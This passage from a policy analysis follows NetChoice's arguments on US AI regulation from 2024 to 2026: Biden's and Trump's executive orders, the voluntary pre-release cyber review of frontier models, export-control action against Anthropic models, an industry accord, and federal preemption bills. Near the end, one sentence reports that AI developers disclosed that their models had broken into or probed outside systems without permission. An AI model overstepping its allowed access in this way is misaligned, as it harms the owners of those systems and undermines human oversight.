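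Hedger cared about a voluntary document because state laws cite it. If a state tells companies to follow NIST's framework, a federal revision can change what those companies have to do without a vote in the state legislature. As evidence, Hedger quoted a law firm's note of 11 September 2024 that gave three examples. One was California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which the note said "requires" developers to consider NIST guidance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill later that month, more than a year before Hedger cited it. Another was an order by Newsom on the state government's own use of AI. The third, Colorado's law on high-risk AI, supports Hedger's point because it gives companies that comply with the framework a defense against enforcement. His argument still holds, but Colorado's is the only law among the three examples that binds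 private companies.

Hedger had a stronger case on Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of AI chips and model weights. The Commerce Department had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but more than five months later it had neither formally rescinded it nor issued a replacement. A company planning a data center abroad has good reason to want to know which rules will apply. Hedger's evidence about the cost of regulation in Europe was weaker. He wrote that compliance accounted for 45% of European startups' technology costs. That figure came from a report by the consultancy Strand Partners and Amazon Web Services, whose parent company, Amazon, is a NetChoice member.

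### Requests and outcomes

| Request | Filing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Replace Order 14141 | March | Trump revoked and replaced it on 23 July 2025 |
| Settle antitrust cases, starting with Google | March and October | No settlement before the search ruling; a judge rejected the toughest remedies in September 2025 |
| Undo Biden's merger-filing changes | March and October | Partly granted by October 2025; the new form and merger guidelines remained |
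| Pass a national privacy law that preempts state laws | March and October | Not passed by October 2025 |
| Restore full expensing | March | Congress restored it in the tax law of July 2025 |
| Rely on existing law | March | The Action Plan favored repealing rules over adding them |
| Replace the AI Diffusion Rule | October | Rescission announced in May 2025 but not completed by October |
| Revise the NIST framework | October | Still in progress in August 2026 |

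NetChoice got most of what it wanted on data centers. Trump's Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), revoked Biden's order and offered federal land, financial support and faster environmental reviews without that order's labor and clean-power conditions. But it also favors some energy sources over others, since it names equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants and does not mention wind or solar.

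Google's relief came from Judge Amit Mehta, who wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case", because products such as ChatGPT had begun to compete with Google. Hedger told OSTP that the court had rejected the Justice Department's proposals, but this is incomplete. According to the title of the Congressional Research Service note he cited, the court rejected only structural remedies and endorsed "behavioral remedies", meaning limits on Google's conduct.

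A granted request does not show that NetChoice caused the result. Trump had signed the law that introduced full expensing in 2017, so he hardly needed persuading. NetChoice's influence is a little more plausible on Order 14141, because Trump had seemed to like the idea in January but revoked the order in July. However, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) gives the official reason as the order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements". Hedger had complained about climate rules but not about diversity programs, and Trump had been attacking both since his first day in office.

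The Action Plan had many other possible sources. According to CSET, OSTP received more than 10,000 comments, and the plan included many ideas from the most prominent respondents. Several large companies had also complained about a patchwork of state laws. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Americans for Prosperity praising the plan in terms much like NetChoice's. The call for comments required respondents to let the government reuse their text "without attribution", so even a passage copied from Hedger's comment would not have carried NetChoice's name.

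### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation, as EPIC's *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) noted. On 11 December, Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order instead. Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Trump also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He asked his advisers to draft a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws but leave alone those on child safety and a few other subjects.

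NetChoice praised the order the same day in *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork*, saying it "would preempt overly burdensome state rules" while Congress worked on national ones. That overstates the order's effect, because a president cannot cancel state laws by executive order. The laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them, a state backed down, or Congress or an authorized federal agency overrode them. Hedger argued that the federal government was the right regulator for AI because AI tools are interstate commerce. But the Constitution gives Congress the power over interstate commerce, and NetChoice had accused Biden of making AI rules that only Congress could make. NetChoice could reply that Trump's order mostly told officials to sue, study and draft, but most of Biden's order also consisted of instructions to officials.

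NetChoice also welcomed the order's section on transparency. It said Trump had tasked the Federal Communications Commission with "developing transparency rules for AI development". The order only directs the commission's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws. NetChoice was looking forward to a federal reporting requirement as a replacement for state rules, eleven months after it had celebrated the end of an earlier federal one.

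## The return of federal model review in 2026 and NetChoice's response

On 2 June 2026, sixteen months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed an order asking AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models early. The main reason was the risk of hacking, as models such as Anthropic's Mythos were exposing serious security flaws in software. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described the order as an attempt to strengthen the country's cyber defenses.

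Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with technology executives present. According to Fortune (2026), he canceled because he disliked the text, telling reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China and everyone else. The earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, as Tech Policy Press noted, and the final order cut this to 30. Some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs before they can be sold, but both versions disclaimed mandatory licensing.

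### How the review works

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

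The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* placed the period before public release, but the order sets no interval between the partners' access and that release.

Trump also told the Treasury Department to work with the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and willing companies to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, checks that they are real, decides which to fix first and distributes the patches. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

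The same report said that some of the order's tasks resembled those in Order 14110. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June order instead contrasted Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's work "hand-in-hand with American industry".

| | Reporting requirement in Order 14110 | Model review in the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes, above set levels of computing power | No |
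| What do developers share? | Information on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
| When? | From the planning of a training run onward | For up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| On what legal authority? | Defense Production Act | No specific statute cited |

Trump's voluntary order asks for more than Biden's mandatory one in one respect, because an agency with access to the model can run its own tests instead of reading a company's account of its tests. But Biden's requirement would have given the government earlier warning, because it covered training runs that a company had only planned.

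The legal difference favors NetChoice, because Szabo had argued in 2024 that Biden was making rules that only Congress could make, and a request that companies can refuse largely avoids that objection. But a voluntary scheme has weaker limits on what officials may ask. The order promises to protect confidential information and intellectual property, but it does not list the permitted questions. The Congressional Research Service warned that participants could face "more probing questions" about a model's design, training data and red-team results. Biden had required companies to report some of the same information.

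### Who was right in 2025?

Critics of the revocation had said that the government would no longer know about dangerous models. The June order supports their view that seeing models early is useful to the government, because Trump's administration, which had condemned Biden's policy as burdensome, now wanted intelligence officials to test models before other outsiders could use them.

The order is weaker evidence that reporting had to be compulsory. NetChoice can point out that Trump sought early access without requiring anyone to provide it. The government also already had some early access through its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is uncertain how much sooner the reports Biden's order required would have alerted officials to a model like Mythos.

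The June review has the same weakness as those agreements, since a developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service noted this weakness and warned that the definition of covered models could be too narrow and the review too short to find the risks.

The June order also leaves out much of what they wanted back. Biden's requirement covered both biological and cyber risks, but the June order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could fall outside the review if it was poor at hacking.

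### Hedger's warning about future presidents

NetChoice responded the same day, supporting Trump's "pro-innovation and growth agenda" but worrying that a later administration could misuse the order's powers, vagueness and precedent. Hedger recalled that NetChoice had "celebrated" Trump for revoking Biden's order. He expected the new order to be "light-touch and collaborative" while Trump was in office.

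Hedger said earlier administrations had pressured and threatened technology companies to advance partisan agendas on social media, and that there was "no doubt" future ones would try the same with AI. He was concerned that Trump's arrangement "will not remain voluntary" without further guardrails or a national framework from Congress.

This is a reasonable reading of the order. The licensing clause provides only that nothing in the section on model review authorizes a mandatory requirement. It doesn't stop an agency from using its powers under other laws, which the order's general provisions expressly preserve. A later president could also revoke the clause, as Trump revoked Biden's order.

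The warning also fits NetChoice's record. Szabo's first complaint about Biden's order was that it expanded presidential power, and when NetChoice praised the revocation, it asked Congress to stop later presidents from coercing social media companies. Hedger had also doubted that AI companies' 2023 commitments to Biden's White House were truly voluntary. Someone who distrusts executive discretion could consistently welcome the end of Biden's order and worry about Trump's order.

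Hedger's doubts about those commitments rested on the government's power over companies, which Trump's administration also has. By Hedger's own account in October 2025, it was still pursuing many of Biden's antitrust cases. If a company could not freely refuse Biden, it is hard to see why Trump should be an exception. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a step in the right direction" and liked that it was voluntary, but he told PBS that giving the NSA director so much discretion over which models qualify and who gets early access was a "dangerous precedent".

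NetChoice may have chosen its wording for tactical reasons. By criticizing a hypothetical successor, it could object to the order without offending the president who signed it, and its members had much other business with his administration.

Events soon tested Hedger's confidence. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which called the demand unprecedented. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considered the use of export control law legally plausible but the facts "murky". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export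 Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published its letter to Anthropic.

Commerce relied on a separate power, so the letter did not make the June review mandatory. Hedger's prediction also came before the letter and covered only how Trump would use the new order. But the episode undercuts the idea that developers had little to fear until Trump left office. A company deciding whether to show the government its next model now had to consider that officials could respond by restricting it.

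Szabo warned in 2023 that bureaucrats could shut down AI investments. In June 2026, officials forced two models offline, but they did so under Trump and used export control powers that Biden's AI order had not created. This supports NetChoice's general distrust of executive discretion but weakens its case that Biden's order was the main source of danger.

### Pressure for stronger rules

Others thought the June order asked too little. JURIST reported that Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticized it. In a statement quoted by PBS, the White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

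In September, a coalition asked in a letter for the confidential review framework to be published. There are good reasons to keep the hacking benchmarks secret, since they could help attackers, but those reasons apply less to the terms on which companies take part. Publishing the terms would help address both NetChoice's concern and the coalition's, because outsiders cannot judge whether an arrangement is voluntary if they don't know what happens to a company that refuses.

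By then the debate had moved beyond hacking by people to AI agents that acted without permission. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had disclosed that month that their models had broken into or probed outside systems. On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Trump, who had called safety warnings a "hoax" earlier in the month, turned to the companies.

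On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Elon Musk and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls, teams to oversee them, an independent auditor, and a board committee to review the findings. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to name someone to oversee it. They noted that the companies were already doing some of what they pledged in the accord or had previously promised to.

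The accord goes beyond Biden's reporting requirement by calling for outside audits, but the audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board instead of the government. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Hedger's objections to the 2023 commitments also apply to this accord. Companies again made broad promises to a president with power over their business. The companies included Meta and OpenAI, both on NetChoice's January 2026 membership list. Hedger had complained that Biden's commitments invited other governments to write rules, and the accord openly raises that possibility, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

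Trump's executive order of the same day had much less to do with safety. It told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The existing legal definition stayed in place while Trump's science adviser took 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. A new statutory definition could eventually change which systems other laws cover, but the order gave developers no new safety duties.

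### The national framework in Congress

Hedger preferred a law as protection against a future president. Trump had published a legislative framework in March 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft bill on 4 June, two days after Hedger's statement.

The draft House bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". It would also write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

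Such a law would address only some of NetChoice's concerns. Congress would make the rules, which meets Szabo's constitutional objection, and a new president would find a statute harder to change than an executive order. But Hedger presented a national framework as a way to keep Trump's voluntary arrangement from becoming compulsory, and the bipartisan draft would compel large developers to disclose risks. Its relief from state laws would also be temporary and limited to laws aimed at model development, so it might not cover many state rules on how businesses use AI.

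*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported on 10 June that the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for federal age verification, the Kids Online Safety Act, and the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas of people. Free speech groups objected. The deal would be awkward for NetChoice because it has challenged state social media laws in court.

Congress was still considering the question at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) said that technology companies had lost the preemption fight in the Senate and in Connecticut, and that Congress was weighing a "floor". In preemption debates, a floor usually means a federal minimum that states may exceed. A floor of that kind would give NetChoice a national AI law, but not the single set of rules it wanted.
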